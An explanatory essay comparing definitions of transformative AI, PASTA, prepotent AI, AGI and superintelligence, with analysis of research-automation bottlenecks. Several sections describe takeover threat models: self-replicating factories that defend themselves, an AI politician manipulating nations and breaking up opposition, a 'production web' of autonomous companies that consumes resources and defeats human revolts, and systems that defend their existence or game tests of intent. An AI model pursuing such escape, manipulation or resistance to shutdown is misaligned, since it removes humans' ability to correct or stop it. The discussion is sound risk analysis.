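Suppose a research project would take people 1,000 days, and AI does its share of the work 100 times faster. The project's new length depends heavily on how large that share is.

| Share automated | Days for the automated part | Days for the rest | Total days | Overall speed-up | Limit if AI were infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 100 | 109 | about 9 times | 10 times |
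| 99% | 9.9 | 10 | 19.9 | about 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 times | none |

In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project runs 1/((1−*p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. When AI does 90% of the work, people's work takes up 100 of the 109 days, so making the AI even faster could save at most 9 days.

The last column matters most for Karnofsky's argument. His loop keeps adding AI researchers, but as long as people have to do a fixed 1% of the work, no number of AI researchers can make the project more than 100 times faster. A 100-fold speed-up would still be astonishing, but the limit rules out a runaway process.

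The calculation assumes that the remaining work keeps its old speed and that nobody can bypass it. Both assumptions could be wrong. If the people freed from the automated 90% all moved to the other 10%, and ten times as many people could do that work ten times faster, the project would take 19 days instead of 109. But extra staff can't make cells grow faster. The remaining work could also slow down, for example if AI systems sent a regulator a hundred times as many proposals. Scientists might bypass some of the remaining work by switching to projects that need less of it.

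Karnofsky came to see this as the weakest point in his series. In a follow-up post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he accepts that automating 99% of the work could have far less effect than automating all of it. AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory approval. Even AI that could do everything might have to wait for the results. Because he says people could still do only a small and limited set of tasks, the "essentially" in his definition allows few exceptions.

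Karnofsky replies that the extreme automation needn't cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since these would supply the energy, materials and computing power to make more of one another. That leaves less to automate, but building robots and mines involves a lot of physical work, where bottlenecks seem most likely. He admits that he hasn't shown in detail how AI could avoid them, and hopes that someone eventually will.

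### How much faster, and how suddenly?

When Karnofsky reposted his forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the definition of PASTA doesn't specify whether science has to go slightly faster or faster by orders of magnitude, though the series sometimes seemed to assume the latter. The commenter also thought that automation could happen gradually. Computers already do calculations, illustrations and simulations that earlier scientists did by hand, so a scientist from the past might say that we have automated the vast majority of science. Going from 90% to 99% automation could take years, with the economy growing at a familiar rate.

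The commenter had a similar complaint about "transformative AI", which is measured against the Industrial Revolution. The world economy almost tripled during that period, from about 1760 to 1840, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. By that standard, the software we already have arguably qualifies.

Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was quite vague and not something he could just hand to superforecasters, people with strong measured records of accurate probability forecasts. But he thought the term referred to something important, and he hadn't seen a better way to describe it. On PASTA, he said he believed some degree of automation would make science advance dramatically faster than it ever has, though he didn't think this was self-evident or that he had tightly proved it. Karnofsky had called the arrival year of transformative AI the number he would probably most value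 a good estimate of. The commenter, still unsatisfied, asked how it made sense to forecast a date if nobody could say what would count as the event.

The commenter is right about the definition. A forecast of 50% by 2060 can help someone decide what to work on, but nobody can score it if people disagree about whether the event has happened. The argument from history is less convincing. If a few human steps limit the pace of science, then automating most of the others should produce only modest gains until those steps are automated too, and this is roughly what has happened. So the past doesn't show what would happen once AI could do those steps.

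Gradual automation needn't mean gradual growth either. Raising the automated share of the work from 90% to 99% raises the limit in the table from 10 times to 100 times, and reaching 99.9% raises it to 1,000 times. If people's share of the work halved every year, the limit would double every year. Discoveries could then seem to come very fast even while the number of automated tasks seemed to grow slowly. However, scientists tend to find new work for people once machines take over the old work, which could stop the human share from shrinking so steadily.

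### A century of progress in a decade

Karnofsky left the size of the speed-up open, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They measure AI's contribution by how many human researchers, working remotely, would be needed to match it. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

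Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends described, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends mean the number of AIs doing research could grow about 25-fold each year. If people and AI each contributed one unit of research effort, then a year later people would contribute at most 1.05 units and AI about 25, so the total would have grown about thirteenfold.

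This argument works even if the software loop stalls. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that AI research effort could still increase a hundred billion-fold in a decade if hardware grows to its likely limits and algorithms improve at their usual rate. With the loop, they get a ten quadrillion-fold increase. Their argument therefore depends less than Karnofsky's on AI making better AI, and their measure has the advantage of being a matter of degree.

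The bottleneck problem remains, because all of this growth is in the amount of thinking. They accept that progress would be faster in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. A thirteenfold increase in research effort won't make a clinical trial thirteen times faster. "A century in a decade" is plausible for some fields but is a much stronger claim when applied to technology as a whole.

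### Research automation or broad automation?

Karnofsky argues that research is the work AI has to take over before everything else changes. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They agree that automating all research and development, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think AI would add more by doing ordinary jobs.

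Erdil and Barnett's evidence is about where growth has come from. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Around half of this came from workers having more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from growth in total factor productivity, the increase in output that extra labour and equipment can't explain. They attribute half of that, or 0.4 points a year, to private and public research. Research therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. They also estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times as much as a 1% increase in research does.

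These figures may understate the value of research, because its benefits often go to people who didn't pay for it. Epoch AI finds that even if research caused all of the growth in total factor productivity, its effect on output would be only half that of labour. But the figures come from an economy in which research relies on scarce human scientists. They measure the value of slightly more research, not the value of a system that makes researchers as easy to copy as software.

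Erdil and Barnett don't think the software loop would get very far. They accept that if research effort were the only input, a runaway loop would be about as likely as not, which is also MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. But AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, so the dispute is largely about how well extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computers only if the elasticity is at least 1.

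Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in AI research, so Erdil and Barnett used a figure of 0.7 from one study of manufacturing. With that elasticity, equal weights on the two inputs and a fixed number of computers, the standard formula implies that even infinitely many AI researchers would raise research output only about fivefold. Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, which would allow only a doubling. Erdil and Barnett conclude that a loop like this would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient. But a factory isn't much like an AI laboratory, and they admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be unusual.

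They also challenge Karnofsky's idea that PASTA is narrower than AGI. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that AI could do only six through abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples, following safety procedures and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI could do all of that, it would already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs, so PASTA would arrive after a long and very visible wave of automation.

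This is a good objection to PASTA as Karnofsky defined it, since science as a whole includes a lot of laboratory work. It is weaker against the loop, because that could start with AI research, which mostly happens on computers. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum gave other reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers are expensive to employ, their work is lightly regulated, and AI companies understand it better than they understand other people's work. One commenter added that governments competing for power might care more about automating chip design or military research than about raising total output.

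The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Erdil and Barnett ask what will produce most of AI's economic value, while Karnofsky asked what could bring about a radically unfamiliar future. A new weapon, for example, might bring about such a future while contributing almost nothing to economic growth.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both channels in one model. Discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to produce a singularity, or runaway growth, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if further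 tasks were automated quickly enough. The simulation supports Karnofsky's suggestion that fully automating a limited set of activities might be enough, though it assumes that software research no longer needs people.

Economists have begun to drop the assumption of full automation too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) replaces it with a condition on how fast automation is proceeding, which researchers can already observe. This could make "all" less important, because it might be enough for the human share of the work to shrink quickly. But nobody has settled whether the real economy meets such a condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two tasks that remain to be done: estimating when acceleration would sustain itself once economic feedback is included, and modelling research taste. Research taste is the judgement about which questions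 are worth pursuing, and it could be one of the last parts of the job that people keep.

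## Prepotent AI: danger defined by what humanity could no longer stop

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat (for now, the Earth) in a way that is at least as impactful as humanity and that humanity couldn't stop. PASTA and APS systems don't have to meet that last condition, since people might be able to switch them off whenever they like. "Prepotent" is a rare English word meaning very powerful or predominant. Its relatives in several Latin-descended languages mean something closer to "arrogant" or "despotic", which is more specific than Critch and Krueger intended.

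To know whether a system is prepotent, you would have to know what would happen to the world after its release, including what people could do about it. The definition doesn't mention intelligence, planning or the kind of work the system does.

### The two clauses

The impact clause requires the system's effects to be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A program that wrecked the world's banks, for example, would fall far short of this threshold.

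The other clause requires the transformation to be unstoppable, meaning that no group of people alive at the time, including humanity as a whole, could halt or reverse it even if they all suddenly agreed that it should end. Changing the transformation's direction does not count as stopping it.

In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch imagined a robot that sells very cheap solar panels door to door. It might be transformative if it ended the use of fossil fuels and made countries less dependent on each other for energy. But it wouldn't be prepotent, because people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door. Giving up electricity would be very hard because so much depends on it, though Critch thinks humanity probably could if everyone decided to. He sees this kind of dependence as a major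 way for an AI technology to become unstoppable.

### From transformative to unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as the part of Karnofsky's "transformative AI" that people couldn't stop. The match is only rough, because transformative AI has to cause a transition comparable to one of the great revolutions, while the impact clause in the definition of prepotent AI refers to humanity's whole effect on the Earth. On a strict reading of that clause, AI that caused an unstoppable change only on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would be transformative but not prepotent.

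Within prepotent AI, Critch and Krueger define a smaller category, misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) or "unsurvivable AI", whose deployment would create conditions that humanity can't survive. This use of "misaligned" is much narrower than Carlsmith's. A prepotent system that kept everyone alive in permanent misery would not be misaligned in this sense. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he thought "unsurvivable" was the better word, but that they chose "misaligned" because some early readers preferred it.

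Each category has its own deployment event, after which people have fewer options:

| Deployment event | What people might still be able to do |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Stop or reverse the transformation |
| Prepotent AI | Influence the transformation, but not stop or reverse it |
| MPAI | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

A deployment event occurs when someone releases a system that already qualifies for a category, or when a system already in use comes to qualify. Because each category contains the one below it, the event for a broader category can happen before or at the same time as the event for a narrower one, but never after it.

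Critch and Krueger give an example of a system that becomes prepotent after its release. Group A deploys a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects online but lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm and uses it to gain the missing ability, which makes the system prepotent even though neither group built a prepotent system.

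A system can become prepotent without changing. If a war destroyed much of humanity's ability to organise, people might be unable to stop a technology they could previously have controlled. Prepotence therefore depends partly on humanity, so someone could inspect every line of a program and still not know whether it was prepotent. Carlsmith's three properties, by contrast, belong to the AI system.

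### Three routes to prepotence

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably possible to build, since they see no reason why evolution should have made humans impossible to surpass at controlling their surroundings. They list three abilities that might be enough to make an AI prepotent.

The capability called technological autonomy is close to PASTA. A technologically autonomous system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. It might use this ability to build other, prepotent systems, or it could become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific work across the physical world until people couldn't contend with it, much as other animals can't contend with human industry. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch described a small factory that can do its own science, mine its own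 materials and make more factories. If the factory also built weapons to defend itself, people might realize too late that they wanted it to stop.

The second ability is fast replication. Just as a virus only has to get past the immune system, machines that turned the Earth's resources into more machines would only have to do it faster than civilisation could respond.

The comparison doesn't show that such machines would be easy to build. A virus uses its host for most of the machinery it needs, while a self-replicating machine would have to find energy and raw materials and turn them into working parts. Designing it might take very advanced engineering, even if the finished machine was stupid. Critch finds this route less plausible than technological autonomy, although he doesn't hold a strong view.

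The last ability is social acumen. A system might manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as an event that one person's speeches and writings did much to bring about at a time of political instability. This is good evidence that language can cause enormous harm, but a coalition of other countries eventually defeated Nazi Germany. In Critch's own scenario, an AI system wins political office, arranges deals between nations and uses threats and offers to break up any group that tries to oppose it, which could keep such a coalition from forming.

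Social acumen seems the hardest of the three abilities to separate from general intelligence. A system that negotiated successfully with every major government would need to understand trade, war, law and much else. But it could still be hopeless at physics, which would distinguish it from Bostrom's superintelligence.

Critch calls prepotence a weaker property than superintelligence, which is true only in the sense that a system can be prepotent with fewer abilities than a superintelligence has. A superintelligence would not be prepotent if people kept it under control or if it had little effect on the world.

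### Why prepotence might lead to extinction

An unstoppable transformation could in principle be good. Critch, for example, imagines AI that builds infrastructure worldwide to look after people's health and education. The human fragility argument connects prepotence to extinction.

The argument starts from the narrow range of physical conditions in which people can survive. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, the right temperature and air pressure, and low levels of radiation and poison. Machines, by contrast, can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system would by definition change the Earth on a global scale in ways people couldn't reverse. If the changes kept compounding, they could eventually remove one of the conditions people need to live. There are many ways this could cause human extinction, even if each one might be unlikely.

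Suppose, for illustration, that human survival depends on 20 conditions, and the transformation has an independent 5% chance of violating each. The chance that it violates at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If careful design reduced the chance for each condition to 0.1%, the total would be about 2%. The overall risk therefore depends on both the number of conditions and how likely the system is to violate each one.

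Critch and Krueger say that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system would probably be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. The argument needs another premise, because developers would choose a design rather than pick one at random, and they and their customers would presumably want to stay alive. The system would also start on an Earth that is already habitable, which a random planet probably would not be.

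They recognise this problem and describe it in statistical terms. The risk depends on the distribution the system is drawn from, which in turn depends on how much effort people put into safety. They don't say how much effort would be enough. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" suggests that we should expect disasters in systems that are both complex and tightly connected. Other research has found that well-managed organisations can run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Decades of safe operation offer only limited reassurance, though, because a prepotent system would have to stay safe indefinitely.

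CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Andrew Critch worked, called the existential threat "arguably inevitable" in its 2020 announcement of his paper with David Krueger, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)". That claim is stronger than the argument supports. The argument gives a reason to expect extinction if nobody tries to make the system safe, but the chance of extinction falls as people try harder.

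The missing premise is most plausible when the developers don't know what they are making. Critch and Krueger classify MPAI deployments first by whether a single team was mainly responsible. If one was, they ask whether it recognised that the system was or would become prepotent, and whether it recognised that the system was misaligned. If the team knew both, they ask whether it deployed the system voluntarily, or whether the system escaped or was obtained by someone else. A team that didn't expect its system to transform the world will have based its safety work on false assumptions. If no team was responsible, perhaps nobody did any safety work on the combined system. In these cases the comparison with a random planet is more reasonable, though still not exact.

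Critch is more pessimistic than the formal argument requires. He told the Future of Life Institute that almost all the prepotent AI people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, and that those who expect it to be easy to align are confused, "but maybe I'm the confused one". He concludes that nobody should build prepotent AI. As long as people can still adjust conditions on Earth, they can gradually correct their mistakes, but with prepotent AI they would lose that ability. You can accept this conclusion even if you think a particular prepotent system would probably be safe.

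### Danger without a dangerous agent

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and different people may have built them. A single robot counts, and so do all the world's trading programs taken together. Critch and Krueger avoid assuming that these systems are agents with goals. When they need to talk about someone wanting something, they usually describe people delegating tasks to AI.

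This lets them consider dangers that nobody would find by studying one program at a time. Critch compares an AI system to a strawberry, which can be counted, and AI technology to strawberry jam, which spreads. A developer might correctly conclude that one system is harmless, but other people might then copy it, modify it and use it everywhere. Critch and Krueger expect this to happen soon after anyone learns to make a powerful system do what one user wants, because others will want the same abilities.

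The result could be a disaster in which every system does what its owner asked. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that existential risk is most likely to come from externalities, which are harms to people other than those making a decision. In his example of pollution, Alice drives to get to work on time, and the harm from her exhaust is spread so widely that she hardly notices her share. Each person has a reason to pollute, even though nobody wants everyone to do it.

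Critch expects companies to solve much of the ordinary alignment problem, because customers won't buy AI that doesn't do what they want and people will be angry with a company whose product is obviously dangerous. But no single company is responsible for what happens when systems from three industries interact, or when several countries compete. He compares this to an American medical appointment that ends in a huge bill because the doctor's office, the insurer and the patient each thought someone else had checked the insurance.

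*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives a real example on a much smaller scale. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People could intervene and reverse the damage, so this was nowhere near prepotence, but it would have been hard to find a single algorithm or developer responsible.

### A pandemic and a self-replicating program

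Suppose an AI system designs a pathogen that kills everyone. If terrorists used the AI as a design tool and released the pathogen themselves, the case would fall outside the scope of Critch and Krueger's work, which doesn't address weapons that people develop with AI's help. If the AI made and released the pathogen on its own, it would look much more like MPAI.

Even then, the system might not meet the impact clause, since removing people and leaving the planet otherwise intact would arguably change it less than people already have. Critch and Krueger avoid this problem by treating every unsurvivable system as prepotent, so wiping out humanity counts as a large enough change.

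The other clause is harder to apply. If everyone on Earth agreed to stay away from everyone else, many diseases would die out, especially in the first few days of an outbreak. But people might not know about the pathogen until almost everyone had caught it. The definition assumes that people agree, but it doesn't specify whether they also have the knowledge they would need. Critch and Krueger also leave open whether an AI system "brought about" the extinction if it only built another system, which then released the pathogen.

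A program that only copies itself from computer to computer wouldn't be prepotent. It might be almost impossible to get rid of, but filling hard drives wouldn't transform the Earth. If everyone agreed, people could also switch off their computers and start again with clean ones. To become prepotent, the program would need a way to affect the physical world on a huge scale, such as control of automated factories that people couldn't shut down.

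### An economy that nobody can agree to stop

Critch and Krueger suggest that an economy could become prepotent. Autonomous corporations might start by managing supply chains or finance, then move into mining, oil and forestry until they could supply one another with everything they needed. People would then have nothing to offer them in trade, and so no economic influence over them. The resulting pollution or resource use would probably be dangerous to people, by the human fragility argument.

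Critch and Russell tell a more detailed version of this story. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and the managers find it can do almost all of their work. Fully automated companies then outcompete the rest. Eventually construction firms, utilities, freight companies and manufacturers form a "production web" that can keep running without people. At first this makes products cheaper and improves life in almost every country. But the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which they learned from human executives. When they no longer need to please people, they begin to use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

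Critch and Russell write that people are by then "unable to stop them from operating". But they also describe a collective action problem about when and how to shut the companies down. In the best case people succeed, but with decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the worst case there is a war between people and the companies, or humanity dies out before it can organise a defence.

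If people could shut the production web down by agreeing to, it isn't prepotent. In that case it isn't MPAI either, even if everyone dies, because MPAI must be prepotent. The unanimity clause therefore seems to exclude the kind of failure Critch considers most likely.

Critch and Krueger come close to noticing this. They describe "extinctive" AI, which leads to human extinction that people could have prevented at every point. They say it may be very important but don't focus on it. They also classify it as a kind of prepotent AI, which works if people can't stop the transformation but could still survive it, but not for the production web, where people could have stopped the transformation itself.

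The clause may be less strict than it looks, because "agreement" is ambiguous. Everyone might agree that a transformation should stop without agreeing on a plan. One country might want to shut down the power stations first, while another refuses because its people would starve. An economy like this might still be unstoppable if agreement means only a shared wish to stop. But if agreement also means a shared plan that everyone carries out, the economy is prepotent only if even that plan would fail.

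Critch uses both standards in the Future of Life Institute interview. He says people can still stop climate change because they would succeed if everyone in the world agreed to stop causing it, which seems to assume that they would act on their agreement. But he counts his socially skilled AI as prepotent because it keeps people from coordinating, even though everyone wants it to stop. Counting only the obstacles that the AI creates could reconcile the two standards. The AI politician creates the divisions between its opponents, while people would have most of their disagreements about fossil fuels anyway. The production web falls in between because people's dependence on it makes their existing disagreements much harder to resolve.

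Critch's web page about *ARCHES* gives a looser definition that avoids some of this difficulty. He describes prepotent AI as globally transformative and "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human efforts. An economy that people could in theory shut down, but almost certainly wouldn't manage to, could meet this standard.

However, "very difficult" is vague, and calling an AI prepotent therefore implies less. Under the formal definition, people have lost the ability to stop the transformation, whereas under the looser one they might still succeed with enough effort. People sometimes do succeed, as when governments signed the Montreal Protocol to ban ozone-depleting chemicals just 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. The looser definition also shifts slightly from stopping the transformation to turning off the AI, which wouldn't necessarily reverse what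 the AI had already done.

The strict definition is useful for identifying a point after which no treaty or change of government would help, but it is a poor guide to when people should start worrying about an AI-run economy. They might make the decisive mistake years earlier, while they could still shut the economy down but couldn't agree on who should bear the losses. The economy might become prepotent later, as it built better defences or people became more dependent on it. It might also kill everyone without ever becoming prepotent.

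### What happened to the word

An early reader welcomed the term "prepotent AI" in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), but it has had a much smaller role in Critch's later work. In March 2021 Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories about AI causing extinction with no single human or machine responsible. Like "prepotent AI", the term in this title does not depend on identifying an agent, but it refers to a process.

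In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell classify risks by who is accountable for them. They ask whether a unified group created the technology, whether that group expected a major impact or harm, and whether it intended the harm. The word "prepotent" doesn't appear in the abstract, introduction or decision tree. The production web belongs to their category for diffuse responsibility, whether or not people could have stopped it. Classifying risks by accountability therefore suits Critch's main concern better than prepotence does.

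*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses another term, omnicide, for an event that kills all or almost all humans. It divides omnicides into unintentional ones and ones in which states, institutions, individuals or AI intend to kill, without using prepotence to draw these distinctions. Its unintentional example is another machine economy, in which robots gain legal rights and become the main consumers and voters, and solar panels replace farmland. Some people revolt, but the machines easily defeat them, and most of the rest starve.

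That economy is probably prepotent by the time of the revolt, though it probably wasn't when people were still granting robots the right to vote. Critch and Tsimerman don't need to find the point where this changed, because the story describes an omnicide either way. Krueger also used a plainer word, "extinction", in the title of his January 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*.

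## The case for keeping AGI and superintelligence

A list of dangerous abilities might leave out the one that matters. Carlsmith's list includes scientific research and political strategy but not fast replication, which Critch and Krueger think might be enough to make a machine prepotent. The word "superintelligence" avoids this problem because a machine that far outperforms people in virtually every domain will have whichever ability turns out to matter.

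### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rely on this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's main claim, that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it, as "one easy call".

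Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain how such a call could be easy. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say they can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, because they would have to play as well as it does, but "it's easy to predict that it will win". You can know which player is better without knowing what moves either will make. In the same way, someone could expect a superintelligence to get what it wants without knowing whether it would use hacking, persuasion or a technology that nobody has thought of yet.

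Bostrom's 1998 definition compares a superintelligence only with the best individual human brains. But people would resist a hostile machine as governments, companies and armies, and a machine more intelligent than any one person might still lose to all of them together. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares assume that even real-world groups of humans can't compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. They use "superhuman AI" for a lower standard, which a machine meets if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true.

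They usually avoid "AGI" because "human-level intelligence" could reasonably mean several different things. They say nobody can name the day chess programs reached human level, but programs that could crush the world champion had clearly passed it. A very high threshold is therefore more practical, because people are less likely to argue about whether a machine has crossed it.

The disadvantage is that a disaster might come before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call superintelligence "plausibly overkill", since an AI wouldn't need to be that intelligent to cause human extinction. The AIs in their book's takeover story start out only slightly smarter than people. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also mentions that minds only mildly beyond our own could possibly come up with highly destructive ideas. According to a review of the book in Lawfare,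 Yudkowsky and Soares leave open the question of what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

The chess comparison is much less helpful for these weaker systems. Stockfish is certain to beat an ordinary player because it is far more skilled and both sides start with the same pieces. If it were only slightly better than its opponent, or started without its queen, you would have to look at the board to predict the winner. An early AI system might also start at a disadvantage, with no factories or army and with people in control of its power supply. Whether it could win would depend on its particular abilities and people's defences, and risk-specific terms direct attention to those details.

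*Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to the sixth chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes his list of "superpowers" that might matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and the ability to increase its own intelligence. It adds that an AI with some narrow skills could use them to acquire others. For example, one that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. That possibility gives some support to the sufficiency argument, because a list of a system's current skills might omit ones it will soon acquire. But it also suggests that one skill could be enough to start with, in which case waiting for a machine that excels at everything would mean waiting too long.

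Stockfish wins because it is good at chess and because it chooses its moves to bring about checkmate. However capable a machine was, it wouldn't defeat anyone if it pursued no goal. Yudkowsky and Soares count this pursuit of goals as part of intelligence, which *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides into predicting the world and steering it towards particular outcomes. Steering is close to what Carlsmith calls agentic planning, so their general term already includes something like one of his three risk-relevant properties.

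### Giving AGI a score

"AGI" is vaguer than "superintelligence", but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make it measurable in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test for this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many different tests and analysing which results were correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that AI researchers had argued about general intelligence largely without using this literature, which already defined it.

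Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each and count a system that scores 100% as an AGI. They describe tasks and give example questions, such as whether it takes longer to make a sandwich than to bake bread, rather than supplying a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. They also recommend rephrasing questions, in case a company has trained its model on the answers.

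Their paper gives scores for two OpenAI models. GPT-5 was only about two months old at the time.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
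| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The domain scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as what it had discussed with someone the day before. Developers can partly make up for this by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as all of a project's code. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they hide a weakness without removing it, and don't expect this one to work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

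This is a gain in precision, because someone who thinks AGI is far away can now say which of the ten scores will be hard to raise. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards, but objects that it still treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% for speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent.

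Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the scores for all ten domains along with the total. They also say equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The choice matters a lot, because multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues more generally that definitions of AGI depend on political, social and ethical values, and that people risk mistaking choices about those values for technical questions.

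*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing the ten domains in advance, so that nobody can declare success by picking the areas where a system does well. But a system that covers many domains may still fail in unfamiliar conditions. A person who does well on ten kinds of test will probably manage an eleventh, because human abilities tend to be correlated. GPT-5's uneven scores suggest that this assumption is less safe for machines. The definition also excludes autonomous agency, and it doesn't specify whether a system that performs well only when prompted can qualify.

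The larger problem for anyone worried about catastrophe is that the score doesn't track power. Planning is one of five abilities that share the 10 points for reasoning, while using a mouse to draw circles quickly is part of one of the ten abilities that share the points for speed. A system with full marks for knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning and none for the rest would score only 40%, but it might be an extraordinary hacker. A system that scored 100% would have the abilities of one highly proficient adult, who wouldn't threaten civilisation, though a million fast copies might.

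The score doesn't measure intent either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predictions can be checked against what happens, so good predictors tend to agree. But systems that are equally good at steering can have different goals, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. No simple test would show which side an AI was on without the AI being able to game it. An APS system can also do exactly what its designers want, so this isn't a reason to prefer Carlsmith's term. His definition has the narrower advantage of covering whether a system plans and whether it understands power.

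Hendrycks and colleagues made AGI measurable, but they don't present their score as a measure of danger, and they thought they needed risk-specific terms as well. They list other strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce dangerous new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can attack critical infrastructure. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can do all of AI research without people and produce much more advanced systems, which makes it similar to PASTA but limited to one field.

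The precision argument is also hard to combine with the sufficiency argument, because the first supports the term "AGI" and the second supports "superintelligence". People can test for AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, but reaching it wouldn't necessarily put anyone in danger. Superintelligence might be enough for a catastrophe, but a test based on what a well-educated adult can do won't measure how far a machine exceeds all of humanity.

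### A word that people can share

Another reason to keep the older names is that people already know them. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic and someone who fears a machine-run economy might both support limits on superintelligence without first agreeing on how the disaster would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares try to make their case this way, comparing advanced AI to an oncoming truck, which people can see without a complicated model of its internals.

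A review in Astral Codex Ten describes a disagreement about how to persuade people. MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedged messages and might respond to a clear one, while more moderate campaigners want to keep good relations with universities, companies and governments. "Superintelligence" suits MIRI's approach better than "APS systems" does, because few people would join a campaign if they had to learn three definitions to understand its name.

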